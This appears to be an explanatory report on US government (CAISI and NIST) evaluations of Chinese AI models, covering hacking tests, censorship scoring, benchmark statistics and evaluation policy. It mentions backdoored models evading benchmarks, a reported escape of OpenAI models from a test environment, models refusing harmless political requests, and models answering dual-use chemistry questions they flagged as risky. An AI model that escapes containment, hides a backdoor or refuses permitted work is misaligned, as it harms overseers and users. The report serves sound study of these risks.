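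The capability tests have the opposite bias, because their scores overstate the gap between the best American and Chinese models for a criminal with no special access. An ordinary customer can't use all the hacking ability that CAISI measured in GPT-5.5, because the public version blocks some requests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the institutes' attacks, and Moonshot released the model's parameters soon afterwards, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

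Running downloaded copies lets CAISI test the model itself and keep its private questions away from Chinese servers, but it doesn't test the websites and apps through which many people use these models. CAISI acknowledged in its GLM-5.2 report that tests of the hosted services might give different results, especially on security. Kimi K3 was an exception, because the institutes first tested it before anyone could download it. They said its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

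Some of the plainest security concerns are about the hosted services. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* warns that DeepSeek stores users' questions, account details and device data on servers in China, and that researchers found what looked like a hidden backdoor in its code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids the storage problem. CAISI's tests of downloaded models could not have detected the data storage or the apparent backdoor.

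None of the published results describes a search for backdoors in the models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a post on his website, Hartford complained that the 2025 evaluation had set off false claims online that DeepSeek's parameters were compromised. He wrote that the evaluation contained "zero evidence" of backdoors or malicious code. NIST's summary supports him, since it reports that the models were easy to trick, which is different from hidden sabotage.

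His argument shows that the claims were unsupported, but not that the models are free of backdoors. A model with a backdoor would pass every benchmark that didn't contain its trigger. Testers would have to guess the trigger or find some sign of it in the parameters, and both are hard.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, wanted Congress to ban Chinese models, including open ones, from critical infrastructure and government devices, and to extend the effort to contractors. A ban would protect those systems from a backdoor that nobody had found. It would also bar them from using GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model available in June 2026. FDD also wanted the US government to support American open models.

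## How does CAISI measure Chinese state censorship in AI models, and is the measure sound?

To carry out the Action Plan's task on Communist Party talking points and censorship, CAISI asks models politically sensitive questions and counts how many of the party's claims appear in the answers. Its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking report the results. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as American models did. Independent studies support the direction of that finding, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the language of the question. The scoring rule also may not capture refusals to answer, the plainest kind of censorship.

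### From a question to a score

CAISI tested DeepSeek with 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, asked in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Because the model writes its own answers instead of choosing from a list, it can evade a question or leave out relevant facts, as it could with an ordinary user.

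CAISI's questions probably grew out of an earlier government project. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a July 2025 Reuters report in The Standard, describes a memo on joint work by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials gave models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 standardized questions in Chinese and English. They recorded whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and used the same two languages in its test, though NIST's summary of the DeepSeek report doesn't mention the earlier project.

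The summary also doesn't identify who wrote the questions, chose the talking points or graded the answers. If all seven models answered every question in both languages, they gave 2,660 answers, so a language model probably did much of the grading.

CAISI's Kimi evaluation defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. Each question therefore needs its own list of talking points to grade the answer against. The evaluation refers readers to Section 7 of the full DeepSeek report for the method.

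In an invented example, the question is "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" and the list has four talking points: that foreign forces plotted the protests, that the army acted with restraint, that hardly any civilians died, and that the crackdown secured the stability that China's growth depended on.

| Invented answer | Talking points it repeats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Troops killed a large number of civilians to end protests for political reform | None | 0% |
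| Troops killed many civilians, but the crackdown secured the stability that later growth depended on | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| The army used restraint against a foreign plot and protected the country's stability and growth | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| "I can't discuss this topic" | None | 0% |

CAISI then averages the scores for all the questions. If a model scored 75 percent on this question, 25 percent on one about Taiwan and 0 on eight others, its alignment score would be 10 percent. A model that repeated a tenth of the talking points on every subject would get the same score, so the average doesn't distinguish heavy repetition on a few subjects from light repetition on all of them.

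The refusal scores 0, the same as the frank answer. CAISI's chart is labelled "CCP censorship evaluation results", and higher scores mean more censorship. If the graders applied the definition literally, a model that refused every question would appear to have no censorship at all, though they may have treated refusals differently. The method in the July memo avoided this problem by scoring engagement separately.

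### The results by language

The rates for DeepSeek's V3.1 come from Ticong.

| Model | Question set | Chinese | English | Spanish and Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 190 questions, September 2025 | 12% | 5% | No published score |
| American comparison models | 190 questions, September 2025 | 2–3% | 2–3% | No published score |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expanded set, December 2025 | About 26% | 7% | Minimal |

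CAISI had added questions and talking points by December, and it warned that scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable. Kimi's 26 percent therefore does not show that it is more censored than V3.1. It is more useful to compare Kimi with the other models in the December test, which were GPT-5, a Qwen model and two DeepSeek models. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

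NIST's fourfold figure combines three DeepSeek models and doesn't show the difference between languages. V3.1's rate was four to six times the American rate in Chinese, but only about twice as high in English. If the rates are shares of answers, as Ticong describes them, V3.1 repeated a talking point in about 23 of 190 Chinese answers and about 10 of 190 English ones, against 4 to 6 for an American model. With so few cases, chance could move V3.1's English rate by about three percentage points either way. That is enough to explain its gap with the American models in English, but the gap in Chinese is too large to be explained by chance.

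Language matters partly because Chinese training text contains a great deal of state media and lacks much of what the censors have removed. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Nature* whose researchers found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They then trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a further 6,400 examples of news that the Chinese state had scripted. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy.

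The same researchers asked American models political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. A gap between languages therefore does not prove that a developer has censored its model, and some of Kimi's gap may come from ordinary Chinese text. But the American models rarely repeated the misleading claims on CAISI's list, even though their training text made them more favorable to Beijing.

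Language also determines who is affected. A Spanish-speaking customer of a shop that runs its help desk on Kimi K2 Thinking would probably never see a Chinese Communist Party talking point, but a Chinese-speaking student in California who asked the same model about Xinjiang might well see one.

Other researchers disagree about how much language matters. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found that party framing rose from 24 percent of answers in English to 59 percent in Mandarin on the ten most affected topics. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The difference may arise because RSF tested public chatbots, while CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without the company's service around them.

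### Refusing, leaving out and repeating

A censored model can refuse a question, answer but omit what the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, or state the party's version as fact. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a post by researchers in the MATS training program, quotes two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One told the user to observe the law and ask questions in a civilized manner. The other called the Uyghur issue in Xinjiang an outright lie by people who wanted to hold back China's development.

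A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but one who reads a confident denial may believe it. Omission is the hardest of these failures to notice. It is also the hardest to grade, because the grader needs a list of what a complete answer would contain. Researchers have found DeepSeek's chatbot omitting references to government accountability and civic mobilization from its answers. CAISI's talking points list what should not be in an answer, so a reply that never mentions the dead would score well.

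Censorship can also occur in either the chatbot service or the model itself. Chinese chatbot services filter what users type, what the model writes and what a web search returns. Sometimes the service sends nearly the whole answer to the user's device before blocking it, and the browser never displays it. A company that downloads the model avoids these filters but still gets any censorship the developer trained into the parameters.

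CAISI's scores for DeepSeek's models reflect only the censorship trained into them. *R1dacted* (2025) calls this "local censorship" and reports that it persists in private copies of R1. The paper collects about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger it. Because it selected them for that purpose, they show that English speakers can encounter censorship but not how often an ordinary user would. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models and identified a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It measured the feature's effect by turning it up and down in steps while the model answered 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom.

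A CAISI score for a downloaded copy of a model may not hold for a hosted copy. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about China differently from other models, but that the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Amazon may have changed the model or the instructions given to it.

It is also unclear how easily a buyer can remove the trained behavior. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. In July 2026 Semafor reported on research by the company CTGT showing that the censorship can be undone. CTGT has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells models to businesses. The two findings could both be true if removal takes specialist work that most developers never do. Semafor also reported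 a worry that a Chinese model might skew a financial firm's analysis of risk in China's property market. CAISI's questions on history and politics would not detect that kind of bias.

### What other researchers measure

The academic work of 2025 and 2026 also found that Chinese models censor more than American ones, and one study identified the same model as CAISI did as heavily censored. China Media Project (2025) used data from the nonprofit SpeechMap to show that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released up to June 2025, and that it often gave template answers in the government's standard wording.

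A researcher at the Internet Governance Project (2025) got R1 to call Xi Jinping a dictator and to describe concentration camps in Xinjiang without any advanced jailbreak. These answers show that DeepSeek does not always recite propaganda, but they are consistent with CAISI's numbers, since a model that repeats talking points in 12 percent of its answers omits them from the other 88 percent.

The studies differ from CAISI's in how researchers find their questions:

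- *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) starts from 12 topics, among them Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and COVID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each, or 960 in all, with instructions to choose well-known facts that Chinese models might distort or refuse to discuss.
- *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) builds prompts from documented cases of censored or controversial content, which leaves less to the researchers' own idea of what is sensitive.
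- *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turns Chinese-language news articles into open questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, after removing names, dates and places. A model can't spot a forbidden name in such a question, so any slant in the answer comes from how it reasons about the subject.

CAISI's questions are about China, so they would miss Chinese Communist Party messaging in answers about other countries, which CEIAS measured. CEIAS researchers asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition parties or ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the other country entirely.

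A model that refuses to help with a political claim may be censoring it or may just be cautious about politics. To distinguish the two, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often a model complies with requests about harmless claims and requests about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests about harmless claims and 18 percent of requests about critical ones. V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about the critical claims (83 percent against 70), so its refusals reflect general caution. CAISI's score has no such baseline within the same model, although its comparison with American models partly serves the same purpose.

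These models are also newer than any for which CAISI published a censorship score in 2025. None of the nine benchmarks in NIST's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro measured censorship, and the July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI concentrated on hacking. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late, and called for them within 72 hours of a model's release. That is probably too fast for careful grading in several languages, but a censorship test with a fixed question set would be one of the quicker tests to repeat.

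### How the government handles bias in American models

The Plan's instruction to CAISI covers only models from the PRC. The White House used procurement rules for models that the government buys. On 23 July 2025, the day the Plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion.

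The order works through contracts. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should write the principles into their contracts and what documents they should collect from vendors. A vendor can be open about its model's built-in judgments by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

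CAISI's public scores for Chinese models have no legal effect, whereas a vendor to the government faces a financial penalty even though nobody has to score its model. The order doesn't assign CAISI any testing, but CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI that agencies buy could eventually give it a role.

Some political censorship in American models falls outside both. Osmonbekov also reports on tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Working from Australia, its researchers asked ten models for political criticism about five countries that restrict such speech and five that mostly don't. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five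 about Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, once explaining that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

CAISI has not been instructed to study such refusals, because the models are American. The procurement order covers only what the government buys, and a refusal that comes from caution about foreign law is hard to describe as a partisan judgment the developer deliberately built in.

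### Objections to the measure

The most common objection is that a government is deciding which political claims are misleading. CAISI's phrase "inaccurate and misleading" can cover both factual claims and positions in political disputes. Whether Chinese soldiers killed civilians in 1989 is a factual question, and there is ample evidence from outside any government. But the July memo's example of a model following Beijing's line was support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea, which is taking a side in a dispute. If CAISI's list of talking points contains both kinds, CAISI could easily report them separately, which would make the score for factual claims much harder to dismiss.

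*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* tries to avoid relying on an official version of the truth. It put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to a group of models and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 differed more than the baseline models in all ten categories. The paper includes the caveat that most of its baselines are Western and that Eastern ones might give a different result. The method replaces the government's judgment with the majority view of mostly Western models, which is hardly neutral either. Still, it is reassuring that both methods single out DeepSeek, since they have different weaknesses.

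Grader bias is harder to assess from outside. If CAISI used an American model as a grader, its scores could be too high or too low. A careless grader might count "China regards Taiwan as its territory" as agreement when the model was only reporting Beijing's position, which would make the score too high. But the *Nature* study found American models friendlier to Beijing in Chinese. A grader with the same leaning might miss talking points in Chinese answers, making CAISI's Chinese scores too low and the true gap wider than reported. The study of news-based questions used GPT-4o as its grader and had a person check part of the work. Publishing how often people agreed with the grader in each language would answer most of this objection.

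Hartford also argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this is not a security flaw. The *Nature* experiments support the part about data. But R1 and R1-0528 came from the same company within months of each other, and the later one was more strictly controlled, which looks more like a decision than a side effect of the training data. The July memo found the same pattern across successive Chinese models. According to Remler, Chinese regulations from 2022 and 2023 also require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse content that subverts state power, and developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a public product.

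He also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce and never tested American models for American bias. CAISI has less reason than usual to keep its benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, but a Chinese developer that taught its model frank answers about Tiananmen would be in trouble at home. CAISI could publish at least a good sample of its questions and talking points with little downside.

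He is mostly right about American bias. CAISI put its questions about China to American models too, but it has published no equivalent set on topics such as American wars or surveillance. A company's owner can make a model follow a particular line, which weakens the usual reply that there is no single line to test for because no American law imposes one. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began endorsing Hitler after Elon Musk announced changes to it, according to the Reuters report on the memo.

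The closest thing to the missing test is the other half of the audit without a ground truth, in which the researchers asked 100 questions on politically sensitive American topics. No model stood out, including DeepSeek's, which suggests that DeepSeek's slant is specific to China. The result doesn't show that the American models are unbiased, because the audit detects only models that differ from the others and would miss a bias they all share.

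## What has been built of the evaluations ecosystem?

CAISI's own tests focus on national security risks and Chinese models, so a federal agency that wants to know whether a chatbot will answer its callers correctly has to test it itself. The Action Plan's chapter "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" is meant to help such organizations. It recommends guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations, research on the science of measurement, meetings at least twice a year, and new work for the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations. It names CAISI only in the items on guidelines and meetings. Slides that NIST showed its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026 match the agency's projects to the Plan's recommendations, so they indicate what NIST counts as progress (NIST, 2026).

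### Guidance for agencies that run their own tests

The main document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. It has three parts and a glossary. The first covers setting the goal of an evaluation and selecting benchmarks, the second running the tests, and the third analyzing and reporting the results.

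If the Forest Service wanted an AI assistant to answer visitors' questions about campfire rules, it would first decide what it needs to know, perhaps how often the assistant gets a particular forest's rules right. It would then look for a benchmark that measures something close to that, since a high score on graduate-level science would be little help. Next it would settle the details of the test, such as the model's instructions, how often to repeat each question and how to grade the answers. Finally, it would report the score with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

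CAISI thinks automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, which probably describes many agencies. But the draft is mainly intended for technical staff at any organization that evaluates AI, including AI developers. It is therefore general advice that an agency could use, but someone would still have to adapt it to government work.

In its July 2026 practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended AI 800-2 for its advice on testing agents and linked to the draft. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since, so the guidelines count as started but not delivered.

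NIST has published three related documents.

| Document | Subject | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | 30 January 2026 | Draft, comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for analyzing benchmark results | 19 February 2026 | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment | 6 March 2026 | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an organization's own assessment | 7 August 2026 | Draft, comments closed 6 October |

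The last of these may be the most useful to an agency whose work doesn't match any existing benchmark. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method by which an organization designs an assessment around its own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The system goes through a set of "Events", and testers use "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the qualities the organization wants to measure. For the Forest Service, one event could be a quiz with known answers, and another could be a week in which rangers try out the assistant. A form for recording its mistakes could be a tool. NIST's announcement doesn't mention CAISI.

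The March slides also count NIST's Cyber AI Profile toward the recommendation on agencies' evaluations. That is generous, since the profile covers defending AI systems and using AI in cyber defense, and an agency could follow it closely without learning how well any model does its job.

### Have agencies used the guidance?

CAISI's most direct link to agencies' purchases is the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides centralized purchasing for the federal government. On 18 March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding to improve testing on USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work will include guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would also select and interpret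 benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

NIST's announcement says the Plan "charges CAISI" with supporting the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. This slightly overstates the Plan, whose item on that science doesn't name CAISI.

More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). This shows demand for a shared place to try out models. But an agency can use the platform to summarize documents without evaluating anything, and the announcements name no agency that has applied AI 800-2.

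The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the period to 27 August, concluded that CAISI had an operating evaluation function, but it also found no public record of how agencies used CAISI's findings in procurement or other decisions. It suggested that confusion in the AI industry about the relevance of benchmarks could explain this. In the case of the guidance, a simpler explanation is that AI 800-2 was still a draft, and agencies had little reason to base their procedures on a text that NIST might change.

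The Wilson Center also cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without such records, an agency that bought a poor system would have trouble deciding what to test before buying the next one.

### Why a benchmark score needs an error estimate

NIST AI 800-3 is a joint report by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In December 2025 CAISI listed a technical report on estimating uncertainty among its projects, and this one appeared two months later. NIST's *New Report* explains that its central distinction is between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. One score can estimate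 both, but the uncertainty of the two estimates is different.

Suppose the Forest Service writes 100 questions about its rules, asks a model each one once, and gets 75 correct answers. The testers don't know that the model always gets 70 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 10 right half the time.

If the agency wants to measure performance on just these 100 questions, only the ten uncertain ones can change the score when it repeats the test. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error is √(10 × 0.25) ÷ 100, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from about 72 to 78 percent.

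But visitors will ask other questions, and a fresh set of 100 from the same pool might contain 15 that the model always gets wrong, or 25. The standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100), or 4.3 points. This widens the interval to about 67 to 83 percent, nearly three times its previous width.

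| Test | Margin for these questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | ±3.1 points | ±8.5 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | ±1.0 point | ±8.0 points |
| 400 questions, once each | ±1.5 points | ±4.2 points |

Repeating questions helps little in this example. For *n* questions asked *k* times each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is (*B* + *W*/*k*) ÷ *n*, where *B* is the variance between questions (0.1625 here) and *W* is the variance between answers to the same question (0.025). Asking each question ten times shrinks only the smaller term, *W*/*k*, while adding questions shrinks both. For benchmark accuracy, *B* drops out because the questions are fixed.

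This matters when an agency compares two products. If a second model scores 80 percent, and the agency has asked both models every question ten times, it can be confident that the second is better on these 100 questions but much less confident that it will be better for next summer's visitors. NIST found cases in which two models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Comparing the two models question by question can narrow the uncertainty if they tend to fail on the same questions.

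The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what visitors ask. If the staff wrote mostly tricky questions, or copied them all from the rules of one forest, the interval would be misleading no matter how many questions they used. NIST wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean and what assumptions they are making.

NIST also tested a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 AI models. The method estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together, as CAISI does when it compares Chinese and American models. When its assumptions held, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions about the data than averaging does, though evaluators can check some of them.

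The method can also reveal problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and models, or that the ratings may be wrong even for people.

In another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but the similar averages hid different patterns of error. On the table problems, a model answered each question more consistently, and its accuracy varied more from question to question. A business could probably find the table questions that a model keeps getting wrong and give them to a person. On the logic problems, it might gain more by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer.

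NIST has counted a wide range of other work toward the science of measurement. The March slides include CAISI's tests of agent hijacking and NIST's program for assessing AI's risks and impacts (ARIA), whose pilot evaluation NIST reported on in November 2025. CAISI first described the hijacking tests in January 2025, six months before the Plan, so the Plan can't have prompted them.

### Tests on data that developers have not seen

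An error estimate won't show whether a model saw the questions during training. Suppose a model would get 60 percent of fresh questions right, but a quarter of a benchmark's questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. It would score 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60, or 70 percent. Asking more questions from the same benchmark would narrow the interval around 70 percent without moving it closer to 60.

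NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched on 27 July 2026, is meant to test models on data that has never been public. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory manages it, and the accompanying road map does not mention CAISI (NIST, 2026). Anyone who accepts the rules can contribute an unpublished dataset with a task or submit a model. Data contributors learn how leading models do on their task, and developers learn how their models compare with others on the same task.

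The platform began with three image-analysis tasks, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

- Quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. The test has 641 trials, and scoring uses mean squared error, which penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones.
- Human genome variants, where the model helps judge differences between a person's DNA and a reference. The test has 10,000 trials, scored by average error rate.
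- Public safety events, where the model must recognize events such as emergencies in images. The test has 3,000 trials, scored by a detection cost function.

A detection cost function usually combines missed events and false alarms, weighting each by how serious it is. Suppose one image in 100 shows an emergency. System A misses 20 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other images, while System B misses 5 percent and raises false alarms on 6 percent. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, A scores better (0.040 against 0.064, where lower is better). If a miss counts a hundred times as much, B scores better (0.109 against 0.220). Anyone using the leaderboard needs to know the weights, because a fire department might choose different ones.

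NIST will publish scores with the developers' names and measures of uncertainty. The platform launched with results for one example model, and evaluations were due to start in August. The road map describes four phases, leading eventually to hundreds of tests and fully automated scoring, but gives no dates for them. NIST warns in its *FAQs* on the platform that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data. AI 800-3 gives the same caution about generalized accuracy.

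The data is best protected when NIST runs the model itself, because a developer that hosts its own model can record each question as it arrives. Keeping the data secret also lets owners of sensitive but unclassified records have models tested on them without publishing the records.

The platform's first three tasks measure skill, and none tests whether a model will help with a weapon or follow a hidden instruction. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) nevertheless described the platform as focused on the safety of AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* connected the launch with reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. The connection is mostly one of timing, because testing models on unseen data would not contain a model like that.

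### DualChem

CAISI has helped produce one benchmark that deals with dangerous knowledge. Scale AI published the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026 under a research agreement it made with the center in February 2025. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem fits the Plan's task of building national-security evaluations, although the agreement came five months before the Plan.

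The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, but these questions cover knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of protein synthesis, where the same process can make a good or a bad material.

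Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about 50 percent correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. If the 600 questions are a random sample of similar ones, a single model's score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the best models' advantage over an average one is probably real. How much that advantage matters depends on how well someone like a chemistry student with a search engine would do on the same questions. Scale wants to know how much a model can help a novice, but measuring that directly would take an experiment comparing novices with and without the model.

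The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the questions were designed to have legitimate uses, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, whether a model answered did not depend on its own estimates of risk and benefit. Sehwag's team expected more refusals when a model saw high risk and little benefit, but did not find them. Developers therefore can't assume that teaching a model to recognize danger will also make it act on that knowledge.

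Scale has kept the questions private to stop developers from training on them. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Scale sells testing services and would benefit from more of this work, but his argument that a government needs private tests is sound. The first test took 20 months from agreement to publication, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

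### The twice-yearly meetings

NIST's slides present a series of public webinars by its Information Technology Laboratory as a response to the Plan's recommendation on meetings about building evaluations. More than 1,700 people registered for the March 2026 webinar on international AI standards, and more than 1,000 registered for the April webinar on measuring AI agents.

Two webinars in two months would meet the Plan's required frequency, but they don't otherwise match the meetings it describes. CAISI did not run them, and the first was about standards, not building evaluations. NIST said their purpose was to share updates and ask for feedback, whereas the Plan's meetings were meant for agencies and researchers to learn from each other.

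A meeting in December 2025 fits better. According to NIST, CAISI hosted members of the international network, companies and technical organizations in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss good practice and open questions in automated evaluations. The host and subject were right, but NIST's account does not mention any American agency other than CAISI. Agencies do meet in CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, but that is a working group of government experts.

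Public evidence shows that CAISI has convened people on the right subject at least once, but not that it runs the regular series of meetings the Plan describes. It may have held other meetings in private.

### The NIST AI Consortium

On 29 May 2026, ten months after the Plan, NIST relaunched the AI Safety Institute Consortium under a new name that drops the word "safety". The new scope emphasizes measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. NIST had founded the consortium under the Biden administration with more than 280 member organizations, which first met in person on 7 December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

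Much of the work will be technical. NIST lists six task groups:

- drafting a standard for testing AI systems, to hand over to private standards bodies;
- developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in the ARIA program;
- identifying gaps and open questions in evaluation methods;
- working with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on weaknesses of language models such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning;
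- writing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests;
- sharing methods for evaluating AI in chemical and biological security, which restarts a group from the old consortium.

The fourth group is slightly surprising because the Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. Intelligence analysts still need to know when a model produces false information.

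Existing members can stay if they sign an amendment accepting the new scope. MeriTalk lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members and reported that NIST would review new applicants about twice a year, starting in June 2026. Member companies help write the methods that others may later use to judge their products. NIST gains technical knowledge it couldn't easily get elsewhere, but it has to keep a group dominated by developers from choosing tests that developers find easy to pass.

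The Commerce Department has reconvened the consortium, which in a narrow sense fulfills what the Plan called for. The Plan also called for the consortium to help establish a new science of measurement, and the task groups still have that work to do.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argued in a September 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists that better methods are of limited use if the company under evaluation can choose who applies them. They contrast AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, and with company accounts, which accredited outsiders must audit. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to go easy on a client, and a developer can drop an auditor who doesn't.

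One proposal would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees to finance the system. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a developer could not hire whichever firm promised the most lenient review, as it could now. The proposal also aims to help new auditing firms enter the market.

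Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that federal agencies can't simply do the auditing themselves, because two Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' expertise and independence. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerns the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Instead, they want Congress to give federal agencies a role in overseeing private auditors. But a clearinghouse under government supervision would face some of the same political pressure, since its overseers would set the standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

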